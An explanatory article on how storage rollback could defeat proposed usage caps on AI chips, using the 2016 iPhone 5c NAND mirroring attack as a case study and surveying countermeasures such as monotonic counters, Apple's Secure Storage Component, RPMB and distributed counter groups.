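# Rollback attacks and usage caps on AI chips: how far the iPhone 5c comparison holds

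## What are a usage cap, a stored counter and a rollback attack?

A usage cap is a limit on how much work a computer chip may do before it halts or slows down, and the chip itself enforces the limit. Researchers have proposed usage caps for AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors such as Nvidia's H100 that are built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A usage cap is one of several *hardware-enabled mechanisms*, which are functions in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that ships with it) that report on the chip's use or limit it.

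The main attraction of a cap is that it stays with the chip wherever the chip goes. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers move them there anyway. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank, proposes on-chip limits to enforce those controls first and international agreements on AI training later. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also point out that a stolen or diverted chip is less useful to its new holder if it stops working when its permission runs out. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes on-chip metering and built-in off-switches as technically plausible but without working prototypes. The Chip Security Act, a US bill still under consideration in November 2026, would check where chips are rather than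 cap their use, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### License, meter and throttle

O'Gara and colleagues break a licensed cap into a license, a meter and a throttling action.

The license is a digital message that grants one chip a stated amount of use. It is different from an export license, which is a government's permission to ship the chip abroad. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the example of a small file that identifies the chip, has its own ID number and allows 10^15 clock cycles, or ticks of the chip's internal clock. At a billion ticks a second, a round number for a modern chip, that is a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days of running.

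The regulator, or whoever else issues the license, signs it. A digital signature is a number computed from the text of a message and a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. So long as the chip holds the right public key, its owner cannot forge a license or change 10^15 to 10^18 in a real one. The chip's ID in the file prevents one license from being used on multiple chips. The license's own ID lets the chip reject a license it has already used, provided the chip has a record of the IDs it has accepted.

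The meter is the circuit or firmware that measures use. It could count arithmetic operations, bytes moved to and from memory, or energy. Petrie prefers clock cycles, because every AI chip can count them and they track hours of use closely. Today's chips already count many of these quantities to help programmers find faults, but the user can reset those counters, so they would need changes before they could serve as a meter.

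Throttling means restricting the chip once its allowance runs out. The chip may stop altogether, slow down, or lose only one ability, such as fast memory transfers.

An owner who wants to evade the cap could attack any of these three parts, for instance by tampering with the meter's wiring. Storage rollback leaves the parts unchanged and targets the stored number that links them, which records how much of the allowance has been used or which licenses the chip has already accepted.

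### Keeping a number through a power cut

A chip's working memory is erased when the power goes off. If the usage count were stored only there, the owner could erase it by cutting the power, then load the same license again and get the full allowance back. A designer can reduce this problem by having the chip discard any unused allowance at shutdown, as Petrie's minimal design does, but the chip must still store the IDs of used licenses. Either way, the chip needs *non-volatile memory*, which keeps its contents without power.

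Flash memory, which also holds the photos on a phone, is rewritable and holds a lot of data, but it is slow to write and wears out with frequent writing. *Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, reports that the small non-volatile store in the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in many PCs, had an expected life of about 100,000 writes. One write a second would use that up in less than 28 hours. A meter that ticks a billion times a second cannot save every tick, so it has to save a total now and then.

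A fuse is a bit that a chip can write once and never change back. An antifuse does the same job by making a connection instead of breaking one. MITRE's *MID-064*, an entry in a catalogue of protections for embedded devices, lists security fuses among the kinds of storage inside processors. A chip can count events by burning one fuse for each, but a hundred fuses can count only to a hundred. O'Gara and colleagues think the technique is probably practical only for rare events, such as activating a license.

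A row of fuses used this way is a *monotonic counter*, a stored number that can only go up. *CRISP* (2024), a paper on protecting storage in cloud computing, specifies that the counter can be incremented but never decremented or reset, and O'Gara and colleagues add that it must keep its value while the chip is off. The physical properties of fuses mostly ensure that the count can't go down. Flash memory can be overwritten with any value, so a counter in flash is monotonic only if the circuit that controls writes blocks lower numbers and nobody can bypass that circuit to reach the flash.

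That last condition is hard to meet because the person to keep out is the owner. Most work on chip security has aimed to protect users from somebody else. O'Gara and colleagues observe that with a usage cap, the possible attacker is the user, who has physical access to the hardware and plenty of time. Petrie notes that anyone holding the hardware can usually write to standard flash memory easily.

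### Putting an old record back

The maker of a hypothetical machine allows it three runs. A flash chip beside the processor on the circuit board stores a record that reads "3 uses left". The maker expects owners to try editing the record, so the processor signs it with a secret key that never leaves the processor. If an owner changes the 3 to a 9, the signature check fails.

Before the first run, the owner copies the contents of the flash chip. The machine then runs three times, and after each run the processor writes and signs a new record showing 2 uses left, then 1, then 0. After that, the machine won't start. The owner restores the copied contents and switches it on again. The processor reads "3 uses left", verifies the signature, and runs. Restoring the copy gives the owner back exactly the runs used since it was made, three in this case, and the owner can repeat the process.

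This is *storage rollback*, which means restoring an earlier, authentic copy of stored data. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) defines it by what the device reads afterwards, which reflects only "a prefix of prior operations". The full history of the invented record is 3, 2, 1, 0, and the restored flash contains only the 3.

Why does the signature still check? Write *k* for the secret key, *m* for the record and *S* for the signing function. When the processor writes a record it also stores a tag,

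t = S(k, m).

When one device both signs and checks with the same secret key, engineers call the tag a message authentication code. To check a record, the processor computes S(k, m) again and compares the result with *t*. Nothing in that calculation depends on the date or on anything the processor has signed in the meantime, so a record and tag that passed on Monday will also pass on Friday. The signature proves who wrote the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is the latest record. Petrie makes the same point about a chip's list of used licenses, noting that signing the list would stop crude edits but would not stop someone from reloading an earlier list.

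Encryption does not prevent a rollback either, because the owner can restore an old copy of the record without reading it. The owner only needs to know roughly when the copy was made, and the copy still decrypts with the same key. A separate checksum stored in the same flash does not help, because the owner restores it along with everything else. Chu and colleagues find this gap in the standard tools for encrypting disks and checking their integrity.

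The old record lacks *freshness*, the property of being the most recent version. A device can strongly guarantee that a record is authentic without guaranteeing that it is fresh. A rolled-back record is out of date but still "cryptographically sound", as Parno and colleagues describe it.

Putting a serial number in each record does not by itself prevent a rollback, because the old record comes back with its old serial number. The processor can detect the swap only if it has the current number stored somewhere else to compare. While the power stays on, it can keep that number in working memory. A shutdown erases working memory, and Chu and colleagues conclude that the device then cannot tell a rollback from an ordinary crash. The same limit applies to programs inside a trusted execution environment, a walled-off area of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine.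 *TEE Is Not a Healer*, by Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, notes that this protection covers a program only while the program is running.

So the processor needs to check that a record is current against something the owner cannot restore to an earlier state. This could be a monotonic counter, which only counts up, inside the processor. Suppose one run changes the invented machine's record from "3 uses left, record 7" to "2 uses left, record 8", and the counter moves from 7 to 8 at the same time. After three runs the counter is at 10. If the owner then restores record 7, the processor rejects it because the numbers don't match. Parno and colleagues point out a problem with this simple version. If the power fails after the counter has moved but before the new record has reached the flash, the two never match again, and an honest owner's machine stops working.

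The anchor can also be somebody outside the device. In that case a *nonce*, a number used only once and usually random, ties each reply to a particular request. Petrie suggests this for chips that have no safe memory of their own. At each start, the chip would generate a random number and request an authorization containing it, signed by the regulator. An old authorization contains an old number, so the chip would reject it. The chip would have to contact the regulator every time it starts, and again whenever the authorized amount runs out.

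Nonces are also used in *attestation*, where the chip signs a statement about its own state, such as its firmware version or the licenses it has used, and an outsider checks the signature. If the outsider supplies a nonce for the chip to include, the owner cannot pass off an old statement as current.

But a nonce guarantees only that the message is fresh. Parno and colleagues distinguish replay, in which somebody resends an old message, from rollback, in which the recipient's own state reverts to an earlier version. A chip that took its count from restored flash would sign a new statement containing the nonce and the wrong count. The outsider could detect the error only by comparing the statement with earlier ones.

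### Firmware rollback is a different attack

"Rollback" has a second meaning in chip security. *Firmware rollback* means installing an older, signed version of a device's built-in software. Suppose a manufacturer adds a usage cap in version 5 of its firmware. An owner who can reinstall version 4, which still has a valid manufacturer's signature, can remove the cap. Reinstalling old firmware can also bring back a known security hole.

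The common defense is a ratchet, a number in protected memory that records the lowest firmware version the chip will accept and can only increase. Once the ratchet is at 5, the chip no longer loads version 4. Petrie recommends having the chip attest to the ratchet's value after an update, so that a regulator doesn't have to rely on the owner's claim.

When a chip maker's document mentions "rollback protection", it usually means protection against a return to older firmware. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which lists rollback protection among the features of the component that authenticates the chip's firmware before it starts. Academic writers often use the phrase for protection against the reuse of old stored data. Strackx and Piessens, in *Ariadne*, take it to mean that attackers "cannot present a stale state as being fresh". A chip can have the first kind of protection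 without the second, because the newest firmware, properly checked, could still read an old record of use and act on it.

Both attacks use authentic but outdated data, and a number that can only increase can stop either. In practice, they differ in how often that number has to change. Firmware versions change rarely enough for a handful of fuses to record them, while a usage count changes whenever the chip is working. A firmware ratchet shows that a chip has some protected non-volatile memory. Petrie infers this about the H100 but says it is unclear how much room is left there for recording used licenses.

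In 2016 a researcher at the University of Cambridge defeated the iPhone 5c's limit on passcode guesses by rolling back the phone's storage, which held the count of failed attempts. A usage cap on an AI chip would also depend on a stored number, either of cycles run or of licenses used, so it might have the same weakness.

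## How did NAND mirroring defeat the iPhone 5c's retry limit?

The iPhone 5c kept its count of failed passcode guesses in ordinary flash memory outside its main processor. *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (2016) describes how Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge set that count back. His technique, *NAND mirroring*, is storage rollback applied to a whole flash chip. It is named after NAND flash, the type of memory in most phones and USB sticks. Six months before he published the paper, the FBI's director had said publicly that the technique did not work.

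### The San Bernardino phone

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tafsheen Malik, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shoot-out with police the same day. The FBI seized Farook's work iPhone 5c. It belonged to his employer, the county health department, which agreed to a search but did not know the passcode. Investigators had some of the phone's online backups, but the latest was from October 19, about six weeks before the attack.

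On February 16, 2016, federal magistrate judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI search the phone. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) called for software that would work only on this phone. The software had to bypass the phone's automatic erasure, let the FBI submit passcode guesses electronically instead of typing them, and add no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware required. The FBI would still have had to guess the passcode. The US Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016) had argued that only Apple could provide this help, because the limits on guessing were features that the government "cannot overcome on its own". Apple asked the court to withdraw the order.

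At a House hearing on March 1, Representative Darrell Issa asked FBI Director James Comey about removing the phone's flash memory, copying it many times and making guesses against the copies. Comey replied that he had no idea, according to the transcript in Nextgov's *FBI Director Gets Schooled on Security Tech by Congressman* (2016). Computerworld reported that Apple's general counsel told the lawmakers it might be possible, but that Apple did not know the phone's condition. According to the record published by US Congress, Comey also testified that the FBI had "not found a way to break the 5C running iOS 9", the phone's operating system.

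An outside company soon found a way into the phone. The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) reports that the company came forward on March 16 and demonstrated its technique to FBI leaders on March 20. It had been working on the problem for many months and was almost 90 percent finished in February, when an FBI unit asked it to hurry. The inspector general concluded that Comey's testimony was accurate when he gave it. On March 28 the government told the court that it had the phone's data. The next day Pym withdrew her order and dismissed the pending motions as moot, so the court never decided whether Apple had to comply (*Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016). The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018) reports that the phone held only information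 about Farook's work and nothing about the plot.

Comey would not describe the company's method. When a reporter asked him about NAND mirroring on March 24, he said, "It doesn't work", according to CIO's *FBI chief shoots down theory that NAND mirroring will be used*. His answer implies that the FBI got in another way.

Jonathan Zdziarski, a specialist in iPhone forensics, thought Comey was wrong about mirroring and posted a demonstration within days. In his description, quoted in Techdirt's *iPhone Forensics Experts Demonstrate Basic Proof Of Concept* (2016), he copied two files from the phone, made five wrong guesses, put the files back and restarted the phone, and could then guess again. He compared mirroring to replaying a video game level from a saved position.

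Zdziarski's demonstration depended on a jailbreak, a modification that lets an iPhone run software Apple has not approved. FBI engineer Stacey Perino had told the court in *Declaration of Stacey Perino in Support of Government’s Reply* (2016) that the published jailbreaks for the 5c worked only after somebody had entered the passcode. Zdziarski had therefore shown that the phone would accept an old count, but not that anyone could restore one on a locked phone through the flash chip. He acknowledged this, calling his demonstration a simulation, and said several firms were still testing the hardware version.

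### The phone's defenses

Farook's phone asked for four digits, which allows only 10,000 passcodes. Apple made each guess deliberately slow to check. Its security guide, which Gruber (2016) quotes, gives about 80 milliseconds per attempt. At that rate, checking every four-digit code would take

10,000 × 0.08 s = 800 s,

or a little over 13 minutes. The slow calculation is a serious obstacle for long passcodes but hardly any for short ones, so the phone needed other ways to hold a guesser back.

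The first was a series of growing delays. Apple's documentation, as the Department of Justice summarized it, listed no delay for the first four wrong guesses, one minute after the fifth, five minutes after the sixth, fifteen after the seventh and eighth, and an hour after the ninth. Skorobogatov describes a wait of only about five seconds after the fifth wrong guess and one minute after the sixth, so he could make six quick guesses at a time.

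The owner could also set the phone to erase itself after ten wrong guesses in a row. The county said this setting was on when it gave Farook the phone, and the last backup showed it still on. Daniel Kahn Gillmor (2016) explains in *One of the FBI’s Major Claims in the iPhone Case Is Fraudulent*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, that the phone erased itself by destroying a single key, without which nobody could decrypt the rest of the data. It did this because wiping all the data would take several minutes.

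Delays and erasure would be useless if an attacker could copy the encrypted data to a faster computer and guess passcodes there. Apple prevented this by having the phone compute the key that unlocks the data from both the passcode and a 256-bit key called the UID, which is unique to each phone and set in fuses in its main processor during manufacture. Software on the phone can use the UID in a calculation but cannot read it, and Apple says neither it nor its suppliers keep a record of it. An attacker with a copy of the flash but not the UID would have to search 2^256 possible UIDs, which is infeasible. Every guess therefore had to run on the original phone, under its limits.

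The FBI could not remove the limits by changing the software either, because the phone ran only software that Apple had signed. It also could not reinstall an older, signed version. As Perino explains, the phone sends Apple a nonce with each request to install its operating system and accepts only a signed reply that contains it. The iPhone 5c was protected against firmware rollback, but it had no equivalent check on the count of failed guesses.

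### Why the count could be restored

*iPhone 5c NAND mirroring attack*, a 2018 poster by Skorobogatov and Kuhn, reports that the phone keeps everything that must survive a power cut, including the count of failed guesses, in one NAND flash chip on its main board. The only exception is what the manufacturer fuses into the processor. When the phone starts, the processor reads the count from the flash and has no separate record to compare it with. An old copy of the flash contents therefore passes every check, and the attacker doesn't need to know where the count is stored.

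Erasure has the same weakness. Gillmor pointed out in March 2016 that the key it destroys is also in the flash chip, in an area Apple designed to be easy to wipe. A copy of the chip made before the guessing starts includes this key, so if the tenth wrong guess destroys the original key, restoring the copy brings it back.

The UID, by contrast, was inside the processor, so restoring the flash could neither reveal nor change it. Mirroring works without breaking the encryption. The attacker puts the old data back into the same phone, and its processor goes on combining guesses with the UID. The same data would be useless in another phone. When Skorobogatov tried a flash chip from a different iPhone 5c in his test phone, it did not work because its data belonged to a different UID.

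In its application, the government had described the delays and the erasure as "non-encryption" features. That distinction explains the result, because an attacker could not read the secret that the encryption relied on but could overwrite the number that the limits relied on.

Improving the software that enforced the limits did not stop NAND mirroring. Perino notes that Apple had moved the delay and the count out of the phone's user interface in about version 8.4 of its operating system, after guessing programs began bypassing them there. When the FBI ran one of these programs on a jailbroken iPad with a later version, the delays took effect. But Skorobogatov could still roll back the count in the flash of phones running version 9.3, which was later still.

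### The Cambridge experiment

Skorobogatov did on the hardware what Zdziarski had simulated in software. He bought used iPhone 5c phones, made wrong guesses until a phone imposed its one-minute wait, and then restored the flash. The phone allowed the same number of guesses again. A colleague's post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of the Cambridge security group, describes a demonstration on August 19, 2016. The colleague typed six wrong codes and the phone locked. After Skorobogatov restored the changed parts of the flash, the colleague could type six more.

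The parts cost less than $100, but the work took four months, according to AppleInsider's *Professor proves NAND mirroring attack thwarts iPhone 5c security protocols*, which cites the BBC. Much of the difficulty came from undocumented features of the flash chip and its connection to the processor. Skorobogatov judged that most of Apple's hardware countermeasures were "security-through-obscurity", meaning they worked only until someone figured them out.

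In the first version of the attack, he restored the phone's original chip after every six guesses. Trying all four-digit codes this way takes at most

10,000 / 6 ≈ 1,667 restores.

One cycle of restoring, restarting and guessing took about 90 seconds, so the whole search would take

1,667 × 90 s ≈ 150,000 s,

or just under 42 hours. Skorobogatov gives it as about 40 hours. This is the worst case, in which the right code is the last one tried. For a randomly chosen code, the average would be half as long.

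This version wears out the chip. A phone normally spreads its writes across the flash so that no area ages too fast, but restoring the same areas repeatedly defeats this. Skorobogatov puts the limit for such chips at a few thousand rewrites. A search of 1,667 restores is within that limit, but nobody knows how many rewrites a used phone has already been through, and the chip could fail before the right code is found. A six-digit code has a million possibilities and could need more than 160,000 restores, which would very likely destroy the chip. Investigators would also object that rewriting the original chip alters the evidence.

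Using duplicates of the chip avoids both problems, but Skorobogatov's first duplicates failed. He read the original chip in the ordinary way and copied all the data he got onto a second chip of the same model, but the phone would not start with it. The copied data was enough to restore the original chip but not to make a replacement for it. He eventually found that the phone also used hidden areas of the flash that an ordinary copy missed. Once he included them, the duplicate worked in the phone, and the attempt count reset when he swapped chips.

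With duplicates, one chip can be restored while another is in use, which cut the cycle to 45 seconds. The full search of four-digit codes then takes 1,667 × 45 seconds, or about 75,000 seconds. That is close to 21 hours, which Skorobogatov gives as about 20. For six digits the same calculation gives

1,000,000 / 6 × 45 s ≈ 7,500,000 s,

or 87 days, his "about 3 months".

Little of this time is spent guessing. Six guesses at 80 milliseconds each take about half a second, while the phone needs around 35 seconds to start. Skorobogatov and Kuhn later estimated that automating the work, which they did not do, would reduce the totals to about 10 hours for four digits and less than two months for six. The 20 and 40 hours are also calculated, from the length of one cycle. The experiment directly demonstrated that the retry count went back to its earlier value. Because the phone kept no record of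 this reset, the process could be repeated for as long as the hardware lasted.

Comey's "It doesn't work" was therefore wrong about this model of phone, but the FBI may still not have been able to use mirroring in time. The government reported success six weeks after the order to Apple, while Skorobogatov's work took four months on phones he could risk damaging. Gillmor had described the job as routine for any of dozens of data recovery firms, which looks optimistic given the failed copies. Skorobogatov suggested that a well-funded laboratory might have been faster.

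### Limits of the result and proposed countermeasures

The experiment did not extract the UID or any other key, so the strength of the passcode still mattered. There are 36^6, or about 2.2 billion, six-character passcodes of lowercase letters and digits. According to Apple's guide, trying them all at 80 milliseconds each would take more than five and a half years, even with no other limits. With mirroring, at six guesses every 45 seconds, it would take more than 500 years. Mirroring removed the cap on the number of guesses but left each guess slow, so it is sufficient only when there are few possible passcodes.

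Skorobogatov did not attack any later iPhone. He expected the approach to work on models up to the iPhone 6 Plus, because they use the same type of flash chip, and he recommended testing the iPhone 5s and 6. From the iPhone 6s onward, Apple used a faster flash connection that would require more sophisticated equipment to attack. He and Kuhn took apart an iPhone 7 but only examined its signals.

His expectation about the models up to the 6 Plus is weaker evidence than the experiment. Those phones use the same type of flash chip, so similar equipment could probably copy and restore their data. Whether restoring the data would reset the retry count depends on where the phone stores the count and what it checks the count against. Perino had already told the court that the Secure Enclave, a separate security controller, handled the delays and the erasure on the iPhone 6.

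Skorobogatov recommended that users choose a passcode of at least six digits, or preferably eight characters. An attacker would then need direct access to the processor to shorten the wait between guesses. He recommended that manufacturers use robust authentication between the processor and the flash, instead of relying on the connection being proprietary and undocumented.

He also suggested challenge-response authentication in software, to block access to the flash or the replay of old data. In such a scheme, one side sends a nonce, and the other side's answer proves that it holds the right secret. This would expose a duplicate chip that lacked the secret, but it would not by itself expose the original chip with old contents, which could still answer every challenge correctly and then supply the old count. To stop this attack, the flash chip would also have to reject writes from anything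 except the phone's processor, or the processor would need its own record of the latest count.

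## How did later devices stop old storage from being restored?

The iPhone 5c stored its only record of failed guesses in a flash chip, and the phone's holder could restore that chip's earlier contents. A device can detect an old copy of its storage only if a record of the latest state is kept somewhere the holder cannot restore. That record can be inside the device, in protected memory or one-way fuses, or with an outside party, such as on the manufacturer's server.

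### State continuity

Researchers call the goal *state continuity*. Parno and colleagues, who built a system called Memoir to achieve it, define it for a program that runs in isolation from the rest of the computer. After a crash or a power cut, the program should resume in the same state as before. An attacker must not be able to force it into a wrong state, and a crash must not leave it unable to continue.

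This research mainly showed that a very small protected memory is enough. According to *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017), earlier work had shown that a program needs only a trusted monotonic counter in protected storage. It can keep the rest of its data on an ordinary disk, encrypted and signed along with the counter's value. Keyfort, a system for small connected devices described in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), takes this approach. It provides its counters in software because commercial trusted execution environments rarely offer them.

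One counter can cover any amount of data. *CRISP* computes a checksum for each piece of data, then checksums of those checksums, until a single top checksum depends on all the data. It saves the top checksum with the counter's value. If someone restores one old file, the data doesn't match the saved checksum. If they restore all the files, including the saved checksum, the saved counter value no longer matches the counter, so the program halts.

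A power failure at the wrong moment can still leave the counter ahead of the saved data and lock out an honest owner. The program cannot just accept the previous record in such cases, because an attacker can cut the power on purpose. Memoir's solution is to let the program repeat its last step but not take a different one. Its protected memory holds a short summary of every request the program has received,

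h_n = H(h_{n−1}, r_n),

where r_n is the latest request and H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. After a crash, the program accepts the previous record only together with the same request r_n. The same record and request always produce the same answer, so an attacker who repeats the step learns nothing new. One of the programs Parno and colleagues built was a password checker with a limited number of guesses. Rolling it back by one guess would only let an attacker make that same guess again.

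They considered and rejected another design, in which the program computed its answer first and updated the protected record only after outside software told it to. An attacker might learn something about the answer from its size or the time it took to compute, and could then withhold the instruction to update the record. With a password checker, that could allow unlimited wrong guesses. The protected record therefore has to change before any information about the result can leak.

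Parno and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that Memoir is safe, but they assumed the attacker cannot carry out sophisticated hardware attacks, such as physically reading memory. *CRISP* likewise assumes that nobody can tamper with the counter. This research reduces the problem to protecting one number instead of a whole disk. Whether an attacker with the device in a laboratory can change that number depends on the hardware that stores it.

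### Apple's separate memory

The iPhone 5s, released alongside the 5c in 2013, introduced the Secure Enclave. *The Secure Enclave*, a chapter of Apple's security guide, describes it as a subsystem of the main chip that protects sensitive data even if an attacker takes over the core of the operating system. The enclave has no storage of its own. According to the January edition of the full guide (Apple, 2026), it uses attached storage separate from the NAND flash.

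This separate memory connects only to the enclave, over its own set of wires. In devices with the A8 to A11 chips, which include the iPhone 6 through the iPhone X, it was an EEPROM, a small rewritable memory chip. Apple acknowledges that the EEPROM had no dedicated security hardware and that only its physical connection protected it from outside access. Restoring the NAND flash would not change the EEPROM's contents, so the enclave could still compare the two. This offered less protection against someone who could also reach the EEPROM's wires.

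The enclave uses this memory both to limit guesses and to revoke old data when the user changes the passcode, removes a fingerprint or an Apple Pay card, or erases the phone. Without a separate record, someone who restored a copy of the flash from before a passcode change might make the old passcode work again.

Skorobogatov expected mirroring to work on models up to the iPhone 6 Plus, but did not test this. Apple's account gives a reason to doubt it for the iPhone 6 and 6 Plus, because copying the flash would miss anything the enclave had recorded in the EEPROM. Mirroring might still work on those phones, since Apple does not specify where they counted failed guesses. Apple's table of chips starts with the A8, so it does not cover the A7 in the iPhone 5s.

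With the A11, Apple added replay protection for the enclave's working memory, which is stored in the device's ordinary memory chips. The enclave attaches a changing number to each block of data and protects those numbers with a tree like the one in *CRISP*. The top of the tree is stored in a small memory inside the enclave.

Starting with the A12 chip in 2018, Apple replaced the EEPROM with a dedicated security chip called the Secure Storage Component. It has unchangeable startup code, a random number generator, a secret key unique to each device, and circuits for encryption and for detecting physical tampering. It and the Secure Enclave communicate over an encrypted and authenticated protocol, so a wired connection to the chip is no longer enough to gain access.

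### One passcode attempt in a counter lockbox

Devices first released in fall 2020 or later, such as the iPhone 12, have a second version of the component with *counter lockboxes*. Each lockbox contains a random 128-bit number (a salt), a 128-bit verifier for checking the passcode, an 8-bit count of attempts and an 8-bit maximum.

To set up a lockbox, the Secure Enclave combines the user's passcode with the UID, the secret key in the processor's fuses, to get a value *p*. It sends *p* and the maximum number of attempts to the Secure Storage Component. The component generates a salt *s* and uses its own secret key *K* to derive two values,

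(v, e) = F(p, K, s).

The component stores the verifier *v* and returns *e* to the enclave, which needs *e* to unlock the user's data. The component does not have to store *e* because it can derive it again whenever it receives the right *p*.

When somebody later enters a passcode, the two chips go through these steps:

1. The Secure Enclave combines the guess with the UID and sends the result to the component.
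2. The component adds one to the count.
3. If the count is now above the maximum, the component erases the lockbox.
4. Otherwise, the component derives *v* and *e* from the guess. If the new *v* matches the stored one, it returns *e* and sets the count back to zero. If they differ, the enclave does not get *e*, and the count stays where it is.

An iPhone allows ten attempts. According to Apple, ten wrong guesses bring the count to 10, and the next attempt raises it to 11 and erases the lockbox, even if that guess is correct. The salt is then gone, so nobody can derive *e*. Restoring the flash worked on the iPhone 5c, but it does not help here because the flash contains neither the salt nor the count.

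The component has to count each guess before checking it. If it checked first, a guesser could cut the power after a guess failed but before the count went up, then try again without using up an attempt. Apple's component counts first, so an interrupted guess still counts. An owner whose battery dies at that moment loses one attempt, and the next correct passcode clears the count. With a simple counter, a power failure can also lock the owner out, because the count and the data it protects may no longer match. Apple's design avoids this by keeping both in the same component, where they cannot become mismatched.

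The link between the chips also needs protection, because whoever holds the phone may be able to reach the wires. On an unprotected link, an attacker could record *e* while the owner unlocked the phone, or connect a device that answered in the component's place. Encryption stops the attacker from reading *e*, and authentication lets each chip check that it is communicating with its partner. Sending guesses from other equipment doesn't help an attacker, because the right value of *p* depends on the UID. Replacing the component doesn't help either, because the new one would have a different *K* and derive a different *e*.

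This is the manufacturer's description of its own design, not the result of an independent attack on it. The count returns to zero after every correct passcode, so it isn't strictly a monotonic counter and needs only eight bits, which can count to 255.

### Replay-protected blocks in flash storage

Manufacturers that don't design their own security chips can use a *replay-protected memory block* (RPMB), a small area in the standard eMMC, UFS and NVMe storage found in phones, tablets and PCs. The memory card specification also allows for one, according to the SD Association's *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB)*.

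The device's processor and the storage chip share a secret key. As Fukami and Buurke explain in *Keyless Entry* (2025), the manufacturer can program the key into the storage chip only once. After that, the chip accepts a write to the block only if it comes with a message authentication code made with that key. Each write request also includes the current value of a counter that goes up after every successful write, so the chip rejects an old request if someone sends it again. Anyone can read the block, so it is suitable for counts and version numbers but not for secrets.

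Fukami and Buurke describe how a phone can use the block to make erasure permanent. The phone derives its encryption key partly from a number *c* in the block,

k = F(device secret, c).

A factory reset or too many wrong passwords raises *c* by one. Someone who then restores the entire ordinary flash gets the old encrypted data back, but the phone now derives a different key and cannot decrypt it.

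In a message to the Linux kernel developers, Martin (2021) argued that limiting PIN attempts requires only a counter whose value the processor can authenticate, not secure storage. Researchers studying state continuity reached the same conclusion.

The protection depends entirely on the shared key, and anyone who learned it could write a false count. The key also ties the storage to one device, so the SD Association expects manufacturers to use the feature mainly in products that pair a specific card with a specific device.

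Researchers have published weaknesses in the block. Western Digital's *Replay Attack Vulnerabilities in RPMB Protocol Applications* (2020) disclosed that the protocol did not fully guarantee freshness, and left the fix to the makers of the processors and software that use it. Fukami and Buurke later used a physical attack to overwrite the blocks in two of the three storage chips they studied, all from one manufacturer, without knowing the key. The first weakness also requires physical access, as Hatleback describes it in *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB) protocol does not adequately defend against replay* (2020). That requirement helps protect an owner from remote attackers, but it doesn't help a manufacturer limit what the owner can do.

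### Counters in PCs and servers

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip in many PCs, also has monotonic counters. The specification that Parno and colleagues worked with required at least four of them, but the chip only had to support one increment every five seconds. The chip also had to provide only 1,280 bytes of protected memory, and the system reserved part of that for other purposes.

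Intel built counters into SGX, the trusted execution environment in some of its processors. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) found that these counters were stored outside the processor, in a passive flash chip that the computer's startup software also used, and described this as a security concern. It also found that reinstalling Intel's supporting software deleted all the counters, and that about a million writes wore out the memory.

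*CRISP* compares the limits of these counters. The last column below is calculated from its figures.

| Counter | Maximum number of writes | Time per write | Life at one write a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 1.05 million | 80–250 ms | 12 days |
| TPM | 300,000–1.4 million | about 25 ms | 3.5–16 days |
| RPMB in eMMC storage | about 4.3 billion | about 20 ms | 136 years |

The RPMB figure of 2^32 − 1 is the largest number a 32-bit counter can hold. It is the counter's limit, not an estimate of how long the flash cells would last.

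These limits hardly matter for a phone that counts passcode attempts, but they are serious for a program that saves its state many times a second. Such a program can reduce the problem by updating the counter less often. One version of Memoir writes to the TPM's protected memory only twice each time the computer starts. At that rate, 100,000 writes would last for 50,000 starts, or about 137 years at one start a day. This version can survive a software crash but not a sudden power cut, so it needs a backup power supply.

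*CRISP* groups changes into batches and increments the counter once per batch. Until the counter increments, an attacker can roll back everything in the current batch without detection. Larger batches reduce wear and delay but increase the amount an attacker can undo. *CRISP* lets programmers limit that amount, and a program can also wait for the counter to increment before it does anything important.

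### Records outside the device

When the 5c was on sale, Apple already used a record outside the phone to help prevent firmware rollback. Its server signs each installation of the operating system, and Apple can block an old version by no longer signing it, as Draschbacher explains in *iOS Platform Security* (2026). The phone needs a connection for this only when it installs software. Counting passcode attempts the same way would require a connection at every attempt, but people need to unlock their phones offline.

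Servers in a data center are nearly always connected, so they can keep records for one another. In ROTE, Matetic and colleagues have each machine send its latest count to a group of others. After a restart, it asks the group for the count and compares the answers with its own stored data. The group needs

n = f + 2u + 1

machines, where *f* is the number an attacker may control and *u* the number that may be out of reach at any one time. With one of each, the group needs four machines. An update reaches at least three of them, and after a restart at least three reply. Any two sets of three machines out of four have at least two in common. At most one of those two belongs to the attacker, so the other supplies the latest count.

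An update took one to two milliseconds on a local network, and the scheme has no flash counter to wear out. To roll back one machine, an attacker would have to reset the entire group to its initial state.

Keshavarzi and colleagues worked out how many machines such a group needs when the members' own storage may also roll back. If up to *k* machines may fail in some way, *r* of those may roll back, and *b* others may crash and recover, reliable storage is possible exactly when

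n ≥ 2k + min(b, r) + 1.

A group of three machines can tolerate one faulty machine that can only crash. If that machine may also roll back and at least one other may crash and recover, the group needs four. It would need the same number if the faulty machine could send arbitrary false answers, even though a rolled-back machine follows its program correctly.

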